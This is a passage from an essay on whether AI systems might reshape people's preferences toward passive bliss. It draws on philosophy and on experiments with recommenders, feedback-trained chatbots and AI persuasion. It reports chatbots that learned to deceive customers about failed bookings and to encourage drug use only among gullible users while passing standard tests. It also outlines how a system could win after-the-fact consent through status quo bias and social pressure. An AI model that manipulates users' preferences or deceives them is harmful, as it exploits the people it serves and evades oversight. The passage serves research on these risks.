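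Amartya Sen observed that people who have been deprived for a long time often learn to want little and to take pleasure in small mercies, so satisfaction surveys understate their deprivation. Martha Nussbaum wrote about Indian women such as Vasanti, who had stayed for years in an abusive marriage and regarded abuse as painful but part of a woman's lot. Both concluded that a society should look at people's *capabilities*, meaning what they are able to do and be. A person in permanent bliss has very few capabilities, however content they are.

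Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, applies a capability view to AI. Ruan warns that an AI system may get very good at meeting desires it created or strengthened itself, and would measure the system's value by whether it leaves people with lasting capabilities to flourish.

The household system's gradual plan, described earlier, closely fits the adaptive pattern. The system arranges fewer obligations for its owner and lets her social life decline, and she comes to want what remains. Brain editing fits less well, because she might still be able to see her friends when the system removes her wish to. Elster's objection to processes that work behind a person's back applies to both cases, but the fable about unreachable grapes applies only to the first.

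Donald Bruckner argued in a 2009 article that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and he separates the good ones from the bad by whether the person endorses them. People adapt all the time, and often wisely. If a violinist loses a finger and comes to love teaching, her preference is shaped by what she can no longer do, but it would be insulting to tell her that it doesn't count. His view is the strongest reply to Sen and Nussbaum because it takes contented people at their word unless they have doubts.

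But a system that can reshape what someone wants may also be able to reshape what they endorse when they reflect. The violinist's endorsement is informative because nothing altered how she reflects in order to produce it. Bruckner's test could still work if someone's desires had changed but their ability to criticize them had not, though it would fail if the system had also removed their doubts.

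Preferences by themselves contain no record of any of this. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a ranking that puts career above relationships looks the same whether ambition or social pressure produced it. Similarly, they argue that a list of preferences cannot distinguish moral progress, such as the rejection of slavery, from a shift in taste. Economists and philosophers have tried to correct rankings for bias, addiction or missing information. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone still has to decide what counts as a bias or as full information, and that preferences cannot settle it. Anyone who discounts the flattered man's contentment is therefore judging what a good process is, and should be ready to defend that judgment.

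### Goods that do not depend on approval

Under objective list theories, how a preference arose doesn't matter. If friendship, knowledge and achievement are good for people regardless of what they want, a person in a jar lacks these goods, and endorsing their situation doesn't change that. This explains why someone might pity the monks as well as the woman whose brain the system edited.

Objective list theories have to say who decides what goes on the list. A machine that followed one might push a contented hermit into friendships he finds tiresome, disregarding what he wants. It also seems odd that something could improve a person's life when they don't care about it at all. Parfit suggests a compromise in which a person benefits from having things such as knowledge and love while strongly wanting them. On this view, endorsement is necessary for a good life but not enough by itself. The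 hermit's forced friendships do him little good, and bliss without anything worth wanting does a person little good either.

### The hedonist's answer and Nozick's machine

For a hedonist about well-being, bliss that a person endorses is no loss and may be a large gain. The best argument for this view starts from the difficulty of saying who is harmed. Nobody in this state feels bored, lonely or cheated, and nobody ever will. Whatever they lack never makes a difference to them, so it is hard to see how lacking it could be bad *for them*.

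According to hedonism, however, how good a pleasure is for someone does not depend on whether they endorse it. If the pleasure is the same, forced bliss is as good for a person as bliss they asked for, apart from the distress of the transition. A hedonist may still condemn a machine that forces bliss on people, because hedonism about well-being does not imply that overriding a refusal is right. Hedonists also would not approve of a system that produced craving without enjoyment, as many of the famous electrodes probably did.

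The standard reply is Nozick's experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reprints his 1989 version, in which friendly aliens offer to connect people to a machine for the rest of their lives. They would have any experiences they liked, such as writing a great poem or loving someone and being loved in return, and would not remember having connected. Other people could connect too, so nobody would need to stay unconnected to help them. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and took this as evidence that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

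The argument is an inference to the best explanation. On this argument, so many people refuse because contact with reality really is good for them. Their refusal does not prove this, because most people can value something that is not valuable. Critics have looked for better explanations, and since about 2010 they have tested them in surveys.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice. He asked undergraduates to imagine a visitor telling them that their whole life has been a computer program and asking whether they want to be unplugged. The Chronicle of Higher Education describes the three versions: one gave no details of their real life, one made them a prisoner in a maximum security prison, and one made them a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

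In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave one group of first-year students Nozick's original scenario and another group a more neutral one. In the more neutral scenario, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences took place in the machine. He must now choose one of them permanently and will not remember choosing. The students had to say which would be best for him.

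In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) repeated the Boris question but made the two lives equally happy. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) tested the direct offer again with a larger online sample. In a second version of the offer, all the participant's friends and relatives had already accepted machines of their own.

| Question | Participants | Chose the machine |
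|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine? | 79 | 16% |
| Stay in, with no details of reality? | 24 | 46% |
| Stay in, when reality is prison? | 24 | 87% |
| Stay in, when reality is wealth in Monaco? | 24 | 50% |
| Which life for Boris, with more pleasure in the machine? | 77 | 54.5% |
| Which life for Boris, with equal pleasure? | 81 | 10% |
| Enter a much more enjoyable machine? | 140 | 42% |
| Enter it, when friends and family have machines too? | 101 | 68% |

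People quote the prison result most, but it is the least informative. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13% chose reality when they imagined already being in the machine, but it doesn't mention that the reality was a prison. The Monaco result is more striking because half the students turned down a real life that sounded better than their own.

De Brigard and Weijers explain these results by *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers gives some everyday evidence for it in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013). When researchers rewarded students at random with a mug or a chocolate bar, only about 10% swapped, although swapping cost nothing. In another study, two groups of electricity customers had different combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of each group preferred the combination they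 already had, and 6% preferred the other group's. People also tend to weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equivalent gain, and in Nozick's scenario they would lose their entire current life.

Status quo bias probably does not explain everything. Acceptance rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's scenario and the Boris question. Weijers attributes 16 of those points to removing irrelevant details, 12 to asking about a stranger, and another 12 to dividing the stranger's past between machine and reality. The results with friends and family suggest that many people may also refuse to enter or leave a machine because they are attached to the people they would lose, and it would be unfair to call that attachment a bias.

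Rowland objects that the Boris question was biased towards the machine because the machine offered more pleasure. Someone could believe that reality matters and still think that enough pleasure outweighs it. When the pleasure was equal, 73 of 81 people chose reality. Critics reply that anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should choose it when the pleasure is equal, so the result does not show that people would give up any pleasure for it.

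Participants also had trouble accepting the scenarios as written. In Weijers's study, about a third of those who turned down Nozick's machine gave reasons the scenario rules out, such as that the machine might break down. Guido Löhr found in 2018 that philosophers were no better than other people at avoiding such mistakes.

These results weaken the best-known argument against hedonism, but they don't provide an argument for it. If people refuse the experience machine out of habit, their refusal is poor evidence about whether reality is good for them.

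Nozick's machine is also an imperfect model of wireheading. It offers a rich but false life, while a person in a jar may know where they are and simply feel wonderful. Two other experiments come closer. When Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel but leaves their view of the world intact, the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. In 2021, Kimberly Inglis described a world in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that provides a constant heroin-like high, with no virtual world. Only 5.3% of participants, at a Chinese university, agreed that this was a good future to aim for. Some of them may have been making a moral judgment about everyone's fate, or may have found the picture disgusting or dull, so the figure does not measure how many would accept such a life for themselves.

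### Consent given after the change

Status quo bias makes it easy for a system to obtain endorsement by moving people into bliss first and asking them afterwards. Some will approve because bliss is now the life they have. In the surveys, 16% would enter Nozick's machine and 46% would stay in one they were already in. If everyone willing to enter would also be willing to stay, about 30 people in 100 would refuse to go in and then refuse to come out. This estimate is rough because the two groups answered different questions and a result from 24 people has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Attachment to whichever life they already had would explain both refusals, even if these people never changed their minds about pleasure or reality.

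This makes it easier to satisfy the argument's second premise, that the system can change people's preferences. The system may not have to argue anyone out of their deepest values if most of the approval comes from leaving people where they are for a while.

Status quo bias inflates the earlier refusal as well as the later approval, so it would be inconsistent to discount only the approval. Weijers uses a *reversal test*, proposed by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, to check whether people's judgment changes when the option they rejected becomes the status quo. If someone refuses both to enter and to leave, neither refusal is much evidence about which life is better for them.

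But consent also gives permission. If a surgeon operates on a healthy patient without asking and the patient sincerely thanks him a year later, the thanks are some evidence that the operation went well, but the surgeon still acted without permission. People can refuse a swap because they are attached to what they have, even if they would have been just as attached to the alternative. This status quo bias makes their refusal weaker evidence about their well-being, but others must still respect it. Later endorsement cannot replace consent, because permission has to come before the act. Doctors make an exception for unconscious patients because they cannot ask them, but a system planning to change a healthy adult's preferences can ask first.

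The surveys also complicate the premise that people reject bliss. Acceptance ranged from about 5% for a world of pure pleasure to 68% for a vivid machine that friends and family had already joined. An accurate model of human values would have to include that whole range and the conditions that change people's answers. For a system seeking consent, the most useful condition is probably whether friends and family have joined. The system could first make offers to the 42% who would accept on their own, then wait. More of their friends and relatives would accept as they were left alone, and they would all know exactly what the machine was.

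## What experiments and deployed systems show

An objective that rewards influence changes people only if training finds ways to influence them and those ways work on real people. Researchers have studied the training mostly with simulated users and records from deployed chatbots. They have also surveyed tens of thousands of people before and after a conversation with a language model to measure how much their opinions can change.

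### Recommenders with simulated users

A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning more about its users or by making them more predictable. Ordinary training encourages only the learning, because it corrects the program after each prediction and doesn't reward it for making users easier to predict later. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether a routine change to the training would also encourage the program to change its users.

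They began with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the program did last time, defecting earns half a point more on the current move. A program that maximizes only its current reward should therefore always defect, which earns −0.5 a round, although always cooperating would earn 0. With ordinary training, nearly all the programs defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many copies of a program learn in parallel and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although each program still trained only on its current reward. Cooperating let a program earn more on its next move, so programs that happened to cooperate tended to score well in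 the comparisons and be copied.

Population-based training had a similar effect on a simulated news site, where seeing an article always made users more interested in articles of that kind. It made the recommender more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Krueger and colleagues had built some change into the simulation, so the result shows only how much the training method added, and it added change only when recommenders were above 60% accuracy. Still, the result makes it harder to rule out premise 1 of the argument, that the system's score depends on preferences it can affect. Designers might choose a one-step horizon to protect users from influence, then lose that protection through the way they select among trained models.

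In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues compared recommenders with different time horizons, using simulated users whose preferences changed according to an existing model. A recommender that used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement drove users' preferences to a single point. One that maximised immediate engagement pushed them in the same direction, but less far. When users saw random recommendations, their preferences stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction.

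Carroll and colleagues treated this drift as a safe baseline and measured how far each recommender departed from it. Suppose a man comes to value videos about celebrity feuds at 0.9 each, but would have valued them at 0.2 if he had seen random recommendations. Each such video he watches adds 0.7 to the recommender's departure from the baseline. On their safety measure, the reinforcement learning recommender scored 35% worse than the short-horizon one, which scored 40% worse than one penalized for shifting preferences.

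The recommenders all served the same kind of simulated user, so the differences came from the horizon and from whether the objective counted the shift as a loss. Those are the factors that matter in premises 4 and 5. But the simulated users changed according to rules the researchers had chosen, and Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence real recommenders have on preferences.

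### Chatbots trained on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on a language model in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already safety-trained, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. As a therapist, the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users rated encouragement highly. As a booking assistant whose booking tool had failed, it learned to tell customers that their tickets were booked, or to make them doubt that they wanted to travel. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks when users were undecided about something harmful, such as trying smoking, and more of them went ahead. In that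 setting, the simulated users always had a good experience when they went ahead, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

"On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" acknowledges that most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use. Its experiments therefore divided the therapy users into gullible and independent ones, and only the gullible ones rewarded such encouragement. Even when just 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information. It encouraged their drug use and gave everyone else sound advice.

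Behaviour like this is hard to catch. If 2% of users are gullible, a test with 100 random users has a 13% chance of including none of them (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). The retrained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training, the test scores improved, but the harmful behaviour hardly declined. Using a second language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

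The split between users is the clearest experimental evidence that a model's knowledge of what is good for people does not protect them. The chatbot could still give sound advice and gave it to 98% of users, but it withheld it from the rest because their ratings favoured something else. This supports premises 1 and 5 for the process that trains a model. But each therapy conversation was a single reply to a user who already had the harmful desire, so the chatbot learned to indulge desires rather than create them. Only the undecided users came to choose something they might otherwise have turned down.

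A milder version of this occurred in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users, when OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, fed their anger and doubts, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

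OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the favourable results. The episode shows that approval ratings can push a real product towards winning approval. OpenAI changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much the ratings contributed. The episode also doesn't show whether the model changed what anyone wanted.

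### What users' ratings reward

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. A language model rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The study mostly measures potential because a transcript rarely shows what the user valued beforehand.

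About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In some of these, Claude agreed with users who suspected that relatives or government agencies were stalking them. Severe potential to distort value judgments was rarer. In a typical case, a user repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude called their partner toxic and told them to leave. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

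Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual distortion. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on those beliefs. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it because it didn't sound like them. The December sample contained no detectable case of a distorted value judgment.

That last result is weak evidence that such cases are rare. The method detects a distorted judgment only if the user recognises it and says so in the same conversation. If a chatbot led someone to sincerely endorse a new view of their marriage, that person would not complain, so the method would miss the people this argument concerns.

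In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgments got a lower share than average, probably because those signs often included regret. Users therefore seem to rate conversations lower when they notice and dislike the influence, but to reward some influence they don't notice. Final reward resembles these ratings and can also favour influence that users don't notice.

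Other explanations are possible. Users choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. Some may want to defer to an assistant.

Companies also rarely train on raw ratings alone. Many train a preference model to predict which replies people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, such as a request for a moral verdict, and used a standard preference model to select from up to 32 replies to each. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the replies in general. The preference model did not favour disempowering replies, even though users appear to like them, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of the ratings. But it did not penalise them either, so it offered little of the protection that would make premise 5 false.

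### How far a conversation moves opinions

None of this shows that a system can change people as much as the argument requires. A good deal of evidence now bears on Loosemore's doubt about persuasive power.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. In the average condition, the model moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimate a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

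The researchers also trained some systems to be more persuasive. A second model learned from about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds, and at each turn it picked the most promising of at least twelve candidates. This added 2.3 points for two open-source models, and made a model small enough for a laptop about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. The average gain for commercial models was only about 0.6 points. So optimising a system directly for persuasion does make it more persuasive to real people, though sometimes not by much.

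Personalisation added surprisingly little, 0.43 points on average. In its fullest form, it used the person's initial opinion, their reasons for it, and details such as age and party. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) reports that an earlier experiment found GPT-4 more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information. That figure doesn't show how much the information helped, because it compares the model with people rather than with a model that lacked the information.

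The gain from personalisation was small, so a system's knowledge of its owner hardly makes the owner easier to change over one short conversation about politics. That knowledge might matter more if a household system arranges its owner's days for a year, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, but the most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce the most errors. When instructed to use facts and evidence, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions.

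*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each, and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. No individual human persuader did better than the AI's average once the researchers allowed for chance.

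The advantage came from speed and volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Participants were also poor at spotting errors, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. This weakens the protection that rational persuasion is supposed to offer. The lawyer who gave up her career for a life of idleness could check her assistant's argument against her diaries, but the AI made an average of 37 factual claims per conversation, and few people can check that many.

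The AI also changed people's behaviour. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

These studies measure persuasion in general. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) looked specifically at manipulation, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one condition they told it to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt. In another they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards with arguments slanted the same way.

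On public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics when it had instructions to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many minds they changed, and both mostly did better than the cards. The results were less consistent elsewhere. For investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views people already held. For health supplements, it reversed more people's preferences than the other version or the cards did, and the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries.

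Together, the persuasion experiments strongly support a modest form of premise 2, that a system can change people's preferences. Current models can change many people's opinions on a specific question in under 15 minutes. The policy results also suggest that much of this influence doesn't depend on manipulative tactics, so a system could comply with a ban on such tactics and still influence people considerably.

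### From opinions to values

Somebody may change their mind about defence spending because they learned a fact, or came to think that a different policy serves the same ends, and still want exactly what they wanted before. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) distinguishes attitudes, which concern particular objects such as a policy, from values, which are broad goals such as security, achievement or caring for others that guide choices in many situations. People hold many values at once and differ mostly in how they rank them. That ranking usually changes slowly, over years.

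Even a chatbot that appeals to people's values may change only their attitudes. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that chatbots that framed their arguments in terms of values shifted opinions on defence spending. When the framing did not match a person's own values, it could backfire and harden their position, so in such cases people's existing values limited the chatbot's influence.

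Moral judgments are closer to values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then tried to make them judge some acts more harshly and others more leniently. On the nine-point scale, ratings it tried to raise rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and those it tried to lower fell from about 7.5 to 7.0. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that had discussed neutral subjects.

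The title claims more than the experiment can support. A person can judge a case of favouritism less harshly without valuing fairness any less. The shift in ratings could also be a statistical effect, because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to become more moderate when people repeat them, even without persuasion. Ratings in the comparison condition averaged about 5.5, close to the midpoint, so their average would hardly reveal this tendency. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out, but a larger study that also pushed some ratings away from the middle would be more convincing.

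Rahman and colleagues measured people's values, asking 200 adults in the United States to write advice for people facing real dilemmas and to complete a standard questionnaire about their own value priorities. Before writing about the second dilemma, most participants spent up to ten minutes discussing it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models had instructions to help participants think without recommending anything. The remaining participants read a fixed AI-generated text about the dilemma.

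After the conversations, participants gave more priority to personal goals, such as success, relative to social ones. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale compared with the readers, a small to medium effect. Nobody had told the models to persuade anyone, so a system can influence value priorities without having that goal. But the shift had almost vanished by the next dilemma, so the conversation seems more likely to have brought certain values to mind than to have changed what people fundamentally cared about.

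Deliberate attempts to change people's values can have longer-lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments, none involving chatbots, that found small to medium changes in people's reported value priorities. They also cite a half-hour exercise whose effects were still detectable four weeks later. A language model instructed to run such an exercise might do as well or better.

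### How long the changes last

A change that wears off is worth less to a system than a permanent one. The follow-up results vary widely:

| Study | What the AI changed | Time until follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Value priorities | Next task | Almost nothing |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgments | Two weeks | The whole shift |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political opinions | One month | 36–42% of the effect |
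| Earlier study cited by Tomašev and colleagues | Belief in conspiracy theories, down by 20% on average | Two months | Still lower |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political opinions | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Charitable donations | 4.5 months | Nothing detectable |

The evidence suggests that most of a change in political opinion disappears early and a small part lasts. If 40% of an effect remained after one month and the same proportion were lost every month, about one part in 10,000 would be left after ten months. The 2026 follow-up, at a median of ten months, found about 14%. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues. For the human persuaders, the follow-up found no detectable effect left.

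Fading matters most for premise 4, which is easiest to meet when a system takes a loss once and gains repeatedly afterward. Suppose the reshaped preferences in the bliss example wear off, so that the person has to go through the unpleasant first period again every k periods. Each cycle then scores −10 once and 10 in each of the other k − 1 periods, an average of 10 − 20/k. This is above the 5 available from an active life only if k is greater than 4. If k is less than 4, the system would do better to leave the person alone, however long its horizon.

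But participants in these experiments went back to their ordinary lives after one conversation, with the same friends and the same news. Someone who talks to an assistant every day, or who already lives in the conditions that the system is steering them to like, would have fewer influences drawing them back to their earlier views. Frequent contact could also easily renew the effect. The follow-ups are therefore better evidence about a single attempt at persuasion than about continued exposure to a system.

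### Evidence from real feeds

Field experiments on recommender systems have mostly found small effects on attitudes. Around the 2020 US presidential election, researchers working with Meta gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months in place of the usual algorithmic one. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report that these users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not change significantly. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) describe a related experiment with 23,377 users. The researchers cut content from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight kinds of attitude.

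Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a video platform resembling YouTube and gave nearly 9,000 people either slanted or balanced recommendations. The recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their views on policy.

These results count against the idea that any system that optimises for engagement will soon reshape its users' politics. They are harder to interpret as evidence about longer periods. Many Facebook users had spent years with the algorithm before the experiments began, and removing it for three months would not necessarily undo its earlier effects. The experiments also measured political attitudes, which family, party and news constantly reinforce. Other preferences, such as a taste for chess videos or for spending evenings alone with a screen, might be easier to change.

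The results also don't contradict the persuasion experiments. A feed arranges other people's posts to keep users engaged, while the persuasive models had instructions to change one opinion and could answer each objection. Their listeners were also taking part in paid studies. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted in 2025 that many people would choose to sit through such long, dense discussions in everyday life, and the 2026 study raises the same doubt. This limits premise 2 in practice, though less for an assistant that people already talk to for hours about their own problems.

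### A life that people reject

None of these experiments tried to get people to accept a life they reject. The participants changed their minds about taxes, nutritional supplements or a stranger's dilemma, and little depended on their answers. An average shift of ten points on a policy question can come from people who started near the middle. Many people's objection to permanent bliss is presumably much firmer, and involves attachment to particular people as well as opinion.

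Researchers could not ethically run the full experiment, but they could ask people whether they would enter an experience machine, have a language model argue for entering with a random half of them, and ask everyone again a year later. Survey answers about the machine differ greatly depending on how the question is worded, so the model would probably change some answers. Even a large and lasting shift would only show what people say about an imaginary choice, though it would be better evidence than extrapolating from opinions about defence spending.

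The gradual route that the forum commenter called choice engineering is also untested. Testing it would require a system to influence the same people for months or years while researchers tracked their values. Most experiments on real people involved one or a few conversations. The field studies of feeds lasted months at most and didn't try to steer people in any particular direction.

Premise 3, that preferences for passive bliss are easier to satisfy than people's current ones, has the least evidence. In the simulations, some preferences were easier to satisfy because of how the researchers designed the simulated users. No experiment has measured whether real people would be easier to keep satisfied year after year once a system had narrowed their preferences, or whether they would get bored.

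## Proposals that fix which preferences count

If an objective scores every outcome by a fixed set of preferences that the system cannot alter, the system may still change people, but making them easier to satisfy does not raise its score. Premise 1 of the argument is then false. Designers have to decide whose preferences to use and from what date, and each of the main options serves some people badly.

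### Judging the future by today's people

Hibbard's 2012 paper *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* proposes an early two-stage design of this kind. First, a program observes people, without acting, and learns a model of the world that includes a model of each person. A second program then uses this model to act. It predicts how each modelled person would rate, from 0 to 1, each future it could bring about, and it aims for futures with a high average rating.

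The obvious people to ask are the ones who would be living in that future. The rating from person d is then

u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)),

where z′ is a possible history of the world up to some future date, h_d(z′) is what happens to d in it, and u_d(z′) represents the values d holds by that date. Hibbard saw that this formula would lead the program to modify people's values so that it could satisfy them more easily. He replaced it with

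u_d(z₀)(h_d(z′)),

where z₀ is the history of the world up to the present. The rating now comes from the person as they are today, who explores a simulation of the future before judging it.

Suppose a woman would rate a future of ordinary good service at 0.7 and a future in a jar at 0.05, but would rate the jar at 1 if the program rewired her. Under the first formula, the jar scores higher than ordinary service, 1 to 0.7. Under the second, the jar scores only 0.05, and rewiring her doesn't raise that score because the formula uses only her ratings from before the rewiring.

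Hibbard later generalised this into a "three-argument" utility function, u(h_m, h_x, h′). The program learns its model from the observations h_m, and people as they are at the time of h_x judge the future h′. Setting h_x equal to h′ gives the version that rewards rewiring, and setting it equal to h_m gives the repaired one:

u(h_m, h′) = u(h_m, h_m, h′).

He also concedes in his book that his first proposal, from 2001, had the same fault. In that proposal, an AI would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language and treat it as a reward, so it might alter people to make them express more happiness.

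Hibbard's design also fixes, on the day the second program starts, the list of people who count, because the program could otherwise create new people who were easier to please. He offers no proof that the design avoids all unintended behaviour, but he argues that the program would not cause human extinction, because nearly everyone would rate it close to the lowest possible score, and that it would avoid anything a large majority abhors. Small minorities get much less protection because the program averages people's ratings.

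He also admits that the modelled person visualises the future without living it. This matters for bliss because so little of it is visible from the outside. A woman who watches a simulation of herself lying still may give it a low rating partly because she can't tell how it feels. The formula keeps her out of the jar whatever the reason for her low rating, but a hedonist could fairly object that the rating is partly based on ignorance.

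### Russell on changing preferences

Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, found that his design closely matches the three principles in Russell's book. Russell suggests that people could watch films of possible future lives and say which they prefer, while Hibbard favors interactive simulations.

Hibbard's proposal matches Russell's less closely on uncertainty. In *If We Succeed*, Russell expects a machine's uncertainty about its true objective to make it easier to control and more deferential. Hibbard's acting program takes over only after the learning stage and relies on the single most probable model of the world, so it keeps less of the uncertainty that would make it defer.

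Uncertainty about human preferences is a weaker safeguard when those preferences can change, because even a machine that knew them fully wouldn't know which ones to serve. Russell counts preference change among the unsolved problems of his approach. According to Hibbard, *Human Compatible* warns against the temptation to use AI to engineer human preferences, and Hibbard wholeheartedly agrees. Russell also co-authored the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, which concludes that a straightforward solution may not exist.

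### Initial reward

Carroll and colleagues study a close relative of Hibbard's formula, which they call *initial reward*. The preferences a person holds at the start, θ₀, supply the rating for every step:

Σ R(θ₀; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

In the bliss example, one period of bliss permanently replaces a person's preference for an active life. Over H periods, reshaping the preference scores −10H and leaving the person alone scores 5H. Each period of bliss therefore scores 15 points lower, whatever the person comes to think of it, so reshaping scores worse over any horizon. Under real-time reward, a horizon of five periods was enough for reshaping to score better.

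But the formula protects whatever preferences a person has when the system starts. For someone already in bliss, bliss scores 10H and an active life 2H, so the system keeps them there. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he somehow recovered his natural preferences, the system would influence him back toward conspiracy theories, although by then he would object.

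The starting date therefore matters. If someone installs an assistant after ten years of using an addictive video site, the assistant will protect the tastes the site gave them. A company could also change its customers' preferences with one product and then sell them a second one that faithfully serves those "initial" preferences.

### The reluctant poet

Initial reward removes the system's direct incentive to change people, but the system may still change them as a side effect of giving them what they first wanted. For example, Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life. If, while ambitious, he values each year as a poet at 10 and each year without poetry at 0, then twenty years of poetry score 200, so the system encourages him to start and keeps encouraging him throughout. In Carroll and colleagues' version, Derek would rate each step of that life at −10 once his preferences had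 changed.

The system's behavior is partly defensible here, since a friend might well urge Derek to try. But the friend would also help him give it up after a few miserable years, while a system with this objective would treat his misery as irrelevant.

In another example, which Carroll and colleagues admit is rather implausible, the system has to change a man's preferences to satisfy his original ones. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The system can get him to drink two by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. By his initial preferences, this is a complete success, and the rating rises from −1 to 0. But the anxious Charlie, who now falls short of a higher target, rates his situation at −5.

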